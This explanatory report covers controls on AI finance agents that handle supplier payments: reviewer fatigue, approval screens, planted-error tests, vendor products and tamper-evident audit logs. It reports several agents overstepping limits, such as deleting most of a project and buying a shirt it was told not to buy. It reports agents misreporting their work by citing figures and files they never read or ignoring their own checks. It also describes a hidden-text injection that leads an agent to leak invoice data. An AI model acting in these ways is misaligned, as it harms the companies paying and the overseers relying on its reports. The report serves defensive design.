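The experiment closest to payment approval is in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a preliminary paper by Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026). They surveyed 1,261 finance and human resources managers and asked them to review five documents containing planted errors. Finance managers received budgets. Everyone in a department received the same documents, but the researchers attributed them variously to an AI tool, an "AI employee" or a human employee.

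On average, labelling the work as coming from an "AI employee" rather than an "AI tool" made no detectable difference. But 23% of the managers worked at companies that listed AI agents on their organisation charts. With the "AI employee" label, those managers caught 16% fewer errors, asked for further review 44% more often, and felt less responsible for the result.

The subgroup was probably small. The study's public registration, Bedard (2026), *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, projected about 790 usable participants, which would put only about 180 people in the subgroup, divided among three labels. Still, a company loses nothing by calling its agent a tool and naming the person responsible for its work. The low rate of error detection is more worrying than the effect of the label. The 16% drop was 7 percentage points, which implies that these managers caught only about 44% of the errors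 even when they thought a tool had produced the documents.

Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie studied accountants' work using records from 79 small and mid-sized firms with AI-based accounting software. Firms that used the AI closed their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner and kept more detailed records. But junior staff were more likely to accept the AI's output even when the software had flagged it as uncertain, according to Murray (2025), *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff*. Senior accountants tended to step in when the software's confidence dropped. COSO recommends a review queue for low-confidence matches, and this finding suggests that the queue's effectiveness depends on who reviews them.

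MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that accountants tended to follow the AI on uncertain transactions even when it suggested diverging categories. In the accompanying survey of 277 accountants, 62% were worried about errors in AI-generated reports, so worrying about errors evidently isn't enough to make accountants review carefully.

Firms chose whether to use the software, so some of these differences may reflect the kind of firm that adopts AI. Choi and Xie's *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024) registers an experiment with about 300 accountants that would help settle this, but the registry shows no results.

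Some auditors trust AI too little. Experienced auditors who don't know AI well may be reluctant to accept information from it, according to Moone (2026), *Study: How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice*. Excessive distrust wastes time, but in a payment approver it usually does less harm than excessive trust.

### Approval fatigue

People who receive many similar requests may start to approve them without reading, which is known as approval fatigue. Programmers have the most experience of it, because coding agents ask for permission before running commands, sometimes hundreds of times in a session. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including some that described only a weakness. In 80 of them, one cause was that the user had let the agent act without approval. In 31, the approval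 prompt lacked the information the user needed to judge the request. One user turned off deletion protection so that an agent could clear duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

These are reports of problems, so they don't show what share of all users turn approvals off. A finance approver shouldn't be able to turn them off if changing the agent's limits takes two people. But a button that approves a whole list of payments has much the same effect, so a company should remove it for payments the agent proposes.

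Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what fatigue might do, using 125 actions by coding agents. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes in the first C reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where ℓ is the number of reviews so far. With C set at 50, 39% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer had to look at everything. When software sent only the riskiest 72% of actions to the reviewer, 22% got through. Beyond a certain point, more review made the outcome worse.

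That result follows from the shape of the curve, which Turan assumed rather than measured. Applied to 400 payments, the curve would make the approver 20% reliable from the 90th payment onwards, which seems too pessimistic for someone who approves payments every day. The simulation is more useful as a warning about deliberate overload. A thief could send a company dozens of slightly irregular but harmless invoices in the morning and the fraudulent one in the afternoon.

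Turan also examined whether reviewers agree on which actions are risky. Three reviewers, all language models playing different characters, sorted the 125 actions into safe, needing approval and forbidden. Their agreement was moderate, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One reviewer called 87 actions safe and another only 45. Because the reviewers were not human, the score is weak evidence about people.

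Turan excludes bank fraud from the argument because the facts eventually become known and reviewers can be measured against them. Most payment questions, such as whether an account belongs to the vendor, also have factual answers, though managers may disagree about whether a 9% price rise deserves a query.

### Three reasonable approvals and a stolen payment

Careful approvers can still approve a theft if each of them sees only one step. In this example, a thief has taken over a packaging supplier's mailbox:

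| Date | Request | What the approver saw |
|---|---|---|
| November 2 | Update the supplier's phone number | A routine change that moves no money |
| November 12 | Change the supplier's bank account | A clerk's note of a call to the number on file |
| November 23 | Pay the supplier $12,600 | A genuine order and receipt, and an account that matches the file |

Nobody called the old phone number on November 2, so by November 12 the number on file was the thief's. Nobody would have approved the last request if it had read "Pay $12,600 to an account confirmed only by calling a phone number that arrived by email three weeks ago."

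*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of failure. In its example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the totals. Hidden text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a prompt that shows only this step gives the user no reason to refuse.

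The alternative screen quotes the user's original instruction and shows the exact action, taken from a log the agent doesn't control. It then describes the combined effect of the steps in plain words and links to the evidence. Eighty volunteers, 20 for each of four screens, made 12 decisions each. Half the requests were unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
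|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the original instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The gain from reorganising the log is uncertain, because after adjustment the difference could be from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. The volunteers saw far more unsafe requests than a payment approver would, which may have made them more suspicious. Even so, they approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests on the best screen.

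### The approval screen

For a payment, the screen should show the following, in this order:

1. The payee, account number and amount, from the instruction that will go to the bank.
2. Any field that has changed since the last payment to this vendor, including contact details, with the date and the person who changed it.
3. Every check that failed or couldn't run.
4. The invoice, order and receipt, each one click away.
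5. The agent's recommendation, after the approver has recorded a provisional decision.

Ordinary software, not the agent, should fill in the first three items. It can also add a sentence about the combined effect, as in the example of the changed phone number. An approver shouldn't assume a request is safe just because it has no such warning. In a separate test by Hossain and colleagues, their monitoring software missed about one in ten violations.

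The evidence for putting the recommendation last is indirect. The pathology experts gave their own estimates first and seldom changed them, while the teachers saw the proposed grade first and often stayed near it, but the tasks were too different to compare properly. Still, putting the recommendation last adds only a click or two, and it gives the company a record of how often approvers changed their minds after seeing it.

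### Testing approvers with planted errors

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to check whether people actually review what they approve. Hsu is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks. Under the proposal, a company can't describe an agent as working under human approval just because its software requires a click. If the logs show that people accept everything by reflex, the company must classify the agent as more autonomous.

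The proposed measures include the time people take to approve, how often they edit or reject proposals, and how many planted errors they catch. Approval times, edit rates and rejection rates are easy to collect but also easy to misread. An approver who clears 400 payments in 40 minutes has spent an average of six seconds on each, which is too little, but a long delay may only mean that the approver took a break. A low rejection rate could mean that the approver is careless or that the agent is accurate. Edits are rare by design in payments, since an approver who finds a wrong amount should send the proposal back.

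Planting errors is a more direct test of approvers. Someone outside accounts payable adds a false proposal to the ordinary queue, such as a payment with two digits swapped or a second bill for the same repair. The policy gate uses a list hidden from approvers to block these proposals before they reach the bank, even if an approver accepts them. The tester also has to intercept any query about a planted proposal so that a real vendor doesn't get a call about an invoice it never sent.

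If an approver catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the detection rate is 60%, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20), or about 11 percentage points. The exact 95% confidence interval is 36% to 81%, so the approver might miss anywhere from a fifth to nearly two-thirds of such errors. If a colleague catches 15 of 20, the difference is too small to show that the colleague is better.

With one planted error per working day, the company would have 100 results after five months. If the approver had caught 60 of the errors, the range would narrow to between 50% and 70%. Pooling several approvers' results is quicker, and is enough if the company wants to know how well the process works rather than whom to retrain.

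The overall catch rate also depends on the mix of errors. At the rates Beck and colleagues found, a person checking ten mistyped figures and ten that broke a rule would catch about eight of the first group and three of the second. The total, 11 of 20, is close to the 60% in the example, but it doesn't show that the person missed most of the figures that broke a rule. The company should report each type of error separately and include the types it fears most.

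Approvers should know that the tests exist. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, 93% of participants who were warned that the AI could make mistakes reported noticing some, compared with 81.6% of those who weren't warned. But if the company punishes approvers for missed errors, they may protect themselves by rejecting anything unusual, so it should also count needless rejections.

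### Approving everything, or exceptions and a sample

In the same 3 hours and 20 minutes, the approver could review 40 payments for five minutes each. These could be the 25 exceptions stopped by the gate or the checking model, plus 15 payments chosen at random from the other 375. The remaining 360 would go out without human review.

Which plan catches more bad payments depends on how good the automatic checks are. If a person catches a share c of bad payments in a five-minute review, the checks flag a share f of them, and the random sample covers a share s of the rest, the second plan catches

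c × [f + s(1 − f)].

Here s is 15/375, or 4%. If c is 80%, the second plan does better once the checks flag at least this many of the bad payments:

| Share caught in 30 seconds | Share the checks must flag |
|---|---|
| 30% | 35% |
| 45% | 54% |
| 60% | 74% |

These catch rates are invented, but a company can estimate its own by planting errors. The comparison slightly understates the benefit of approving every payment, because an approver would presumably spend longer on a payment with a failed check. It also treats all bad payments as equally costly.

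Reviewing only the exceptions makes the most sense for established vendors with purchase orders and unchanged bank details, because the gate has good records to compare. A person should review every consulting bill without a purchase order, because the gate has little to check it against. A person should also review all bills from new vendors, the first payment after a bank-detail change, and anything above the company's approval threshold.

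The random sample is meant to find what the checks miss, so ordinary software should choose the payments, and the agent shouldn't know which ones were chosen. Fifteen payments a day come to 300 in a month of 20 working days. Even if all 300 are genuine, as many as 1% of the month's 7,500 unflagged payments, or about 75, could still be bad. Fraud is usually much rarer than that, so the sample is better for finding common mistakes, such as bills charged to the wrong department.

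A firm with 40 payments a month doesn't face this choice. It should spend five minutes on each payment, which takes 3 hours and 20 minutes a month.

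## Deployed finance agents and the records they leave

Most companies will buy a finance agent rather than build one, so the supplier decides much about its permissions, approvals and logs before the finance department sees it. Some of these decisions match the separation of duties that control standards suggest, but others are settings that one administrator can change. The product descriptions below are the suppliers' own claims, except those of Aion Agent, which come from other publishers.

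### Microsoft's Payables Agent

The Payables Agent in Business Central monitors a mailbox, reads PDF invoices, identifies the vendor and drafts an invoice entry for an "agent supervisor" to review. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* states that the agent creates only drafts and never posts an invoice without explicit human approval. The agent's role ends when a draft becomes a purchase invoice, before payment.

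If Microsoft's Payables Agent can't match an invoice to a vendor, the supervisor can tell it to create one, and it fills in as many fields as it can from the invoice. According to Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview*, the new vendor starts out blocked, and nobody can process its invoices until a person unblocks it. Microsoft says companies usually approve vendors and their bank accounts by calling the vendor's finance department.

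Creating the vendor as blocked is a reasonable compromise because a blocked vendor is close to a draft. But Microsoft's instructions suggest unblocking the vendor to process the invoice right away, and the supervisor who asked for the vendor may also be the one who unblocks it. A supervisor in a hurry could activate a vendor created from a forged invoice within minutes. The company should allow only someone outside accounts payable to unblock vendors.

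Microsoft's overview and FAQ don't specify whether the agent can enter or change a vendor's bank account. By default, the agent's permission set covers only what it needs to process invoices, according to Microsoft's *Set up Payables Agent (preview)*. An administrator can't edit that set, but can copy it, change the copy, and assign it to the agent along with any other permission sets. Someone could presumably give the agent access to bank details or payments this way, and it would then no longer be limited to drafts. Before going live, a company should attempt each forbidden action in a test environment, using the agent's actual permissions.

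The agent works through Business Central's screens much as a person would, and it can respond to an error message by changing what it entered. This helps when a date is in the wrong format, but if the error is a duplicate invoice number, changing the number could allow a second bill for the same goods to pass the check. Microsoft doesn't discuss this case, but a company can test it by sending the agent the same invoice twice.

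Microsoft's documentation may also be out of date. The overview lists purchase order matching, approval flows and anomaly detection as unsupported, but Dynamics Communities' *Purchase Order Matching with the Business Central Payables Agent* reports that version 27.3 added order matching and three-way matching. The overview also describes some steps as compulsory in the public preview but expected to become optional later. According to Braintree, the agent has been generally available since update 28.0, which began reaching customers on May 8, 2026. A company should therefore check which steps are compulsory in its own version, and check again after each update. Braintree also recommends testing the control that stops all the agent's tasks before it is needed in an emergency.

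### Aion, Meow, SAP and BILL

Aion, which sells banking, payments and cards to growing businesses, launched its AI agent on November 2, 2026. The agent's work ranges from paying bills to preparing reports for the month-end close (O'Bannon, 2026: *Aion Launches AI Agent for Business Finance, Banking, Payments, Cards & Credit*). According to AI AdValorem's *The AI Finance Desk* (2026), a guide for small businesses, every payment waits until a person with approval rights signs in to Aion and approves it, and a "yes" typed to the agent in Slack, Claude or ChatGPT does not count as approval.

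This is a good rule if it works as described, because a chat message is weak evidence of who typed it and which payment they meant, and a model would have to interpret it. AI AdValorem is a secondary source, so a buyer should get the rule from Aion in writing and then test it, for example by having the agent prepare a $1 payment, typing "yes" in every connected chat, and checking that the payment isn't sent.

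The exception is a standing order, which lets the agent pay one payee up to a set amount on a schedule without asking each time. This resembles the narrow unattended payment suggested earlier for a cloud vendor with steady bills. Aion Agent also uses its own browser to work in vendors' and customers' websites. AI AdValorem advises keeping the list of saved logins short, and notes that no independent source has published the agent's error rates.

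Meow, a financial platform that agents can operate directly, offers three levels of permission. An agent can have read-only access, request payments that a person must approve, or act with full autonomy, which the customer must opt into. Customers can name initiators and approvers and set hard dollar limits, including for wires. Each agent has its own access key, which the customer can revoke immediately. A buyer should ask whether one person can switch on full autonomy alone, and whether the dollar limits still apply when it is on.

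SAP describes an agent that handles payment requests from documents and emails, "triggering payments and delivering status updates". "Triggering" might mean starting an approval process or instructing the bank. If it means instructing the bank, the same agent reads outsiders' emails and releases money, the combination a company most needs to avoid. SAP also advertises bank account checks before payment and a second agent that comments on payment risk. Both would protect a company much more if they can block a payment.

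BILL's platform routes invoices for approval and sends payments. It uses AI to read and code invoices and to flag unusual amounts during approval. The AI also emails vendors on its own to collect W-9s, the US tax forms that give a vendor's name, address and tax number, and enters the results. BILL gives the accuracy of this process as "95+". A W-9 doesn't include bank details, but a company that mails cheques should check whether a returned form can change the address they are sent to.

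In the table, "ask" marks a point to settle with the supplier before buying:

| Product | Create vendors | Change bank details | Approve or release payments, by default | What a customer can loosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Payables Agent | Yes, when a supervisor tells it to; the vendor starts blocked | Ask | No, it only drafts invoices | The agent's permission sets |
| Aion Agent | Ask | Ask | Prepares payments; a person approves them in Aion | Standing orders up to a limit |
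| Meow | Ask | Ask | Not without the customer opting in | Full autonomy |
| SAP's payment agent | Ask | Ask | "Triggers" payments; ask who approves them | Ask |
| BILL | Ask | Ask | Ask | Ask |

The bank-details column matters most. A salesperson's assurance isn't enough to fill it in, because the answer may depend on how the customer sets up the agent. A demonstration is better evidence if the agent has the permissions the customer will use, tries to change an account number, and fails.

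### One payment and one rejection

An audit record is a protected log of what the agent proposed, the results of the checks, who approved the payment and what the bank did. Jing, reviewing earlier work on audit trails, lists fields such as the agent's identity, the person who authorised the action, the data involved and the result of the policy check. The software should write each entry as the event happens, because anyone who assembles the record afterwards can leave things out.

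Here is what the record might contain for the $12,600 packaging payment, number 1042, and for a repair bill that the company rejected:

| Field | Payment 1042 | Proposal 1057 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Payables agent 1; model version; instructions version 14 | The same |
| Documents read | Invoice, purchase order and receipt, each with its fingerprint | Invoice, order and receipt, and last month's invoice |
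| Proposed payment | Packaging supplier, account ending 4471, $12,600 | Repair firm, account ending 2086, $2,900 |
| Rule results | Account, order, receipt and duplicate checks passed; rules version 31 | The same |
| Checking model | No objection | Stopped: describes the same visit as last month's invoice |
| What the approver saw | Saved copy of the screen, with no warnings | Saved copy of the screen, with both invoices and the objection |
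| Decision | Finance manager approved, November 30, 10:42 | Clerk rejected, December 1, 14:10; site manager confirmed there was only one visit |
| Release | Treasurer, November 30, 15:20 | None |
| Bank confirmation | $12,600 to the account ending 4471, December 2, with the bank's reference | None; no matching payment on the bank statement |

The fingerprints are the short codes described earlier, which change if anyone alters the file. Without them, an investigator who opens the invoice next year can't be sure it is the version the agent read. The model and instruction versions matter because a supplier's update could explain why the agent began making a new kind of mistake.

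A saved copy of the approval screen shows whether the manager had the evidence needed to refuse. If the screen showed only "Packaging, $12,600, recommended", the company should add the missing evidence to the screen before blaming the manager.

Rejected proposals are the best record of an agent's mistakes, even though no money moved. A company that discards them cannot calculate how often the agent proposes a bad payment. They can also reveal an attack in progress. For example, five rejected requests to change the same vendor's bank account suggest that somebody is trying to steal from the company, even if each one looked like a misunderstanding on its own.

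A software supplier may not keep its logs long enough for a company to investigate a fraud. Microsoft gives the Payables Agent its own user identity in Business Central and provides a timeline of every step the agent took. But Microsoft stores the prompts and responses for only 20 days, for support requests, and only its own staff can see them. A fraud can easily go unnoticed for a year, and by then the company would have lost the text showing what the agent was told, unless it had saved a copy.

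### Correct answers with no visible source

An agent can also write its own account of a payment, listing the documents it read and the checks it made. For each field that needs review, the Payables Agent adds a tip explaining its reasoning, and Microsoft expects these tips to help users trust the agent's work. Such explanations can help a reviewer find the right document, but a model can write one without having opened the document.

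In *TreasuryQA Bench*, Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents find figures in old financial records. They put 1,435 scanned US Treasury publications in a simulated Dropbox and asked each of ten agents the same 70 questions three times. Every question had one exact numerical answer. The agents had to find the right file, send its pages to a text-recognition service, and name the files they used. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 5.5, answered correctly in 64.8% of its attempts, and the worst in 16.7%.

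Grok 4.7 got 38 of its 210 attempts right. In four of those, the figures it used did not appear in any of its tool results. The answers still counted because the grading program checked only the final number. Tambi and colleagues don't explain where the figures came from. The model might have memorised them in training, as frontier models have with many historical statistics. A company's own invoices are unlikely to be in a model's training data, so an unsourced figure in invoice work would more likely be a guess.

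The same problem is clearer in Grok's wrong answers, about half of which gave figures that appeared in nothing it had read. One reply cited a file that doesn't exist, and another gave the answer as 1234.56. An accounts payable clerk who read only the replies could not have reliably told the four unsupported correct answers from the ones Grok had looked up.

An agent can also do a check properly and then ignore the result. On seven questions, the figure printed in the Treasury's table was wrong, as the table's totals showed. In 30 failed replies, the agent's check had pointed to the right answer, but the agent reported the printed figure anyway. A log entry saying only that the agent "checked the totals" would have been true in those cases, so the record needs to include the result of each check. Ordinary software should then compare that result with the payment the agent proposes.

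An agent can also name the right document and still misread a figure in it. In one question, the correct answer was the June 1945 balance of the unemployment trust fund accounts, $6,679,298,407.45. A faint 8 in the scan looked like a 6, and 16 of the 30 attempts gave a figure $2,000 too low. In accounts payable, a misread digit in an account number could send the whole payment to a stranger, which is another reason to take the number from the vendor master file.

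Tambi and colleagues work for Veris AI, which built the simulated Dropbox, and they chose questions that favour faint, hard-to-read figures. The error rates are therefore a poor guide to how often agents would misread clean modern invoices. The unsupported answers matter more here, because the researchers found them only by comparing the replies with a log of what the tools had returned.

Even that log undercounted the tool calls of three agents and omitted the work of the helper agents that Claude Code can start. A company should record each tool call in the policy gate or the accounting system, which the call has to pass through, rather than rely on the agent's software to report it.

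### A log that nobody can quietly change

Append-only storage allows new entries but blocks edits and deletions of old ones. This protection depends on who can turn it off, which is another reason to give the log its own administrator.

A hash chain makes changes detectable even if the storage fails to prevent them. Each entry carries a fingerprint computed from its own text and the fingerprint of the entry before it:

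hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁),

where eᵢ is the text of entry i, hᵢ is its fingerprint and H is the function that computes fingerprints. Suppose entry 500 records the approval of $12,600 to the account ending 4471, and someone later changes the account to 9083. Entry 500's fingerprint no longer matches its text. If the thief recomputes it, entry 501 no longer matches, because its fingerprint depends on the old one, and so on to the end of the log.

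A thief who controls the whole log can recompute every fingerprint from entry 500 onwards, and the altered chain will look valid. The thief could also delete the last 20 entries without breaking any link. To detect such changes, the company can send the newest fingerprint every evening to someone outside its control, such as its external accountant. Any later change to the entries up to that point will produce a fingerprint that doesn't match the accountant's copy. This does not protect entries written after the company sent the latest fingerprint.

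A hash chain also cannot show whether an entry is true or reveal an event that the software never recorded. If a clerk writes "called the vendor, account confirmed" without making the call, the chain will preserve the false entry.

Missing entries can be an ordinary software fault. When Jing had several programs write to the same log at the same time, entries disappeared without any warning:

| Programs writing at once | Entries lost |
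|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

The log had been complete in Jing's main tests, which ran cases one at a time, so testing payments that way wouldn't have revealed the fault. Some lines were also damaged, and the program that read the log skipped them without reporting them.

A finance department's programs write to the log much less often than a stress test does, so the department would probably lose a much smaller share of its entries. But its busiest moments are also the most important ones. When a weekly payment run starts, the agent, the gate and the payment software may all write to the log within the same second.

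Jing fixed the problem by making each program lock the file, write its entry in one piece, and wait until the entry was on disk. The log then lost no entries in five repetitions at each setting, with up to eight programs writing at once. Each write took about 4.5 times as long, which would hardly matter to a company that pays a few hundred invoices a month.

For payments, it also makes sense for the gate to number each event before it goes into the log, so that a jump from 5,001 to 5,003 reveals a missing entry. The gate can also hold each payment until it receives confirmation that the approval is in the log. An invoice might then be paid late because the log is full, but that is better than paying it with no record.

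### How an auditor would test the record

An auditor who picks payments from the agent's log cannot pick one that is missing from it. The bank statement is the better starting point because neither the agent nor the finance department writes it.

Take the $12,600 that left the account on December 2. The auditor rebuilds its history from the systems that each held a part of it:

1. The mailbox shows when the invoice arrived and from what address.
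2. The purchasing system shows who created the order, and whether it existed before the invoice.
3. The vendor master file's history shows the account number on November 30 and when anyone last changed it or the vendor's phone number.
4. The gate's log shows the proposal, the rule results and the fingerprint of the approved payment.
5. The login records show that the manager and the treasurer signed in separately, as two people.
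6. The bank's confirmation shows the account that received the money.

The recorded times should match the order of events. If an approval is timestamped two minutes before the proposal, either a clock is wrong or someone wrote one of the entries later.

The auditor then repeats the checks, using the documents and the version of the rules in force on November 30. Ordinary rules should give the same result as before. Asking the agent again would prove much less, because models often repeat their mistakes. In the TreasuryQA test, 72 of the 700 pairs of agent and question produced the same wrong number in all three attempts. A second model is also unreliable for checking exact figures, so software or a person should compare the digits. When Tambi and colleagues gave a language model the correct answers and asked it to grade the replies, it accepted 32 wrong ones, most of them off by a single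 digit.

Rebuilding a payment this way might take an hour, so the auditor can do it for only a sample. If a sample of sixty payments shows no problems, the true problem rate could still be almost 5%. Searching for payments without approvals is much quicker, and software can do it for every payment.

For example, suppose the bank statement shows 203 payments out in November, and the log holds 200 approvals. The software compares account numbers, amounts and dates, and finds 199 matches. The approval left over is for the $12,600, which reached the bank's records only in December. That leaves four payments with no approval:

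| Payment | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| $90 | Bank fee, which needs no approval |
| $2,140 | Monthly tax payment, which the tax office collects under an older authorisation |
| $650 | Unknown; a clerk is already asking the bank |
| $3,800 | Looks like the cloud vendor's bill, but nobody approved it |

Somebody may have bypassed the approval gate to send the $3,800, perhaps by logging in to the bank directly, or the payment may have been properly approved and its log entry lost. If the log is known to lose entries, an employee who skipped approval can blame the software, and an honest employee may be unable to prove that the manager approved. If events are numbered, the auditor can at least see whether an entry is missing from around that time.

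The auditor should run a similar search on the vendor master file, checking that every bank account change has an approved request and a record of a verification call. This search matters more than the one on payments, because a payment to a thief's account can have a valid approval. It is also worth submitting a few test proposals that the gate should reject and checking that each rejection appears in the log.

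### Who pays when the records agree

Good records help establish what happened, but they may not settle who has to pay. Luitel (2026), writing in Fortune in August, gives the example of a person who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer has a record of the order, the agent's provider has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task the person set.

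Google's payment protocol, AP2, can supply part of that connection, because its signed mandates tie a payment to limits the user approved. In accounts payable, an approval that covers one exact payment does much the same. The parties could use either to establish whether the agent had permission to make the purchase. If it didn't, they might still disagree about whether the customer, the retailer or the agent's provider should bear the cost.

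The same can happen with a $48,000 payment to a machine-parts supplier. Suppose a thief who controlled the supplier's mailbox diverted the payment by first getting the supplier's phone number changed, as in the earlier packaging example. The agent drafted the right amount, the payment passed every rule, a manager approved it, and the bank paid the account it was given, so nobody disputes any entry in the log.

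The supplier still wants its $48,000. The company can argue that the fraud began in the supplier's mailbox, while the supplier can argue that the company should have called the old number. The software seller can point to the manager's approval, and the bank can say it followed a valid instruction. Who bears the loss depends on their contracts and local law, and the audit record serves only as evidence.

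A company should read its contracts with the software seller, the bank and the insurer before it turns the agent on. It needs to know whether the seller accepts any liability if the agent exceeds its limits, how quickly the company must report a bad payment to the bank, and whether its insurance covers a fraud that an employee approved. The insurer may also want proof that somebody called the vendor, and the clerk's note in the log may be the only proof.
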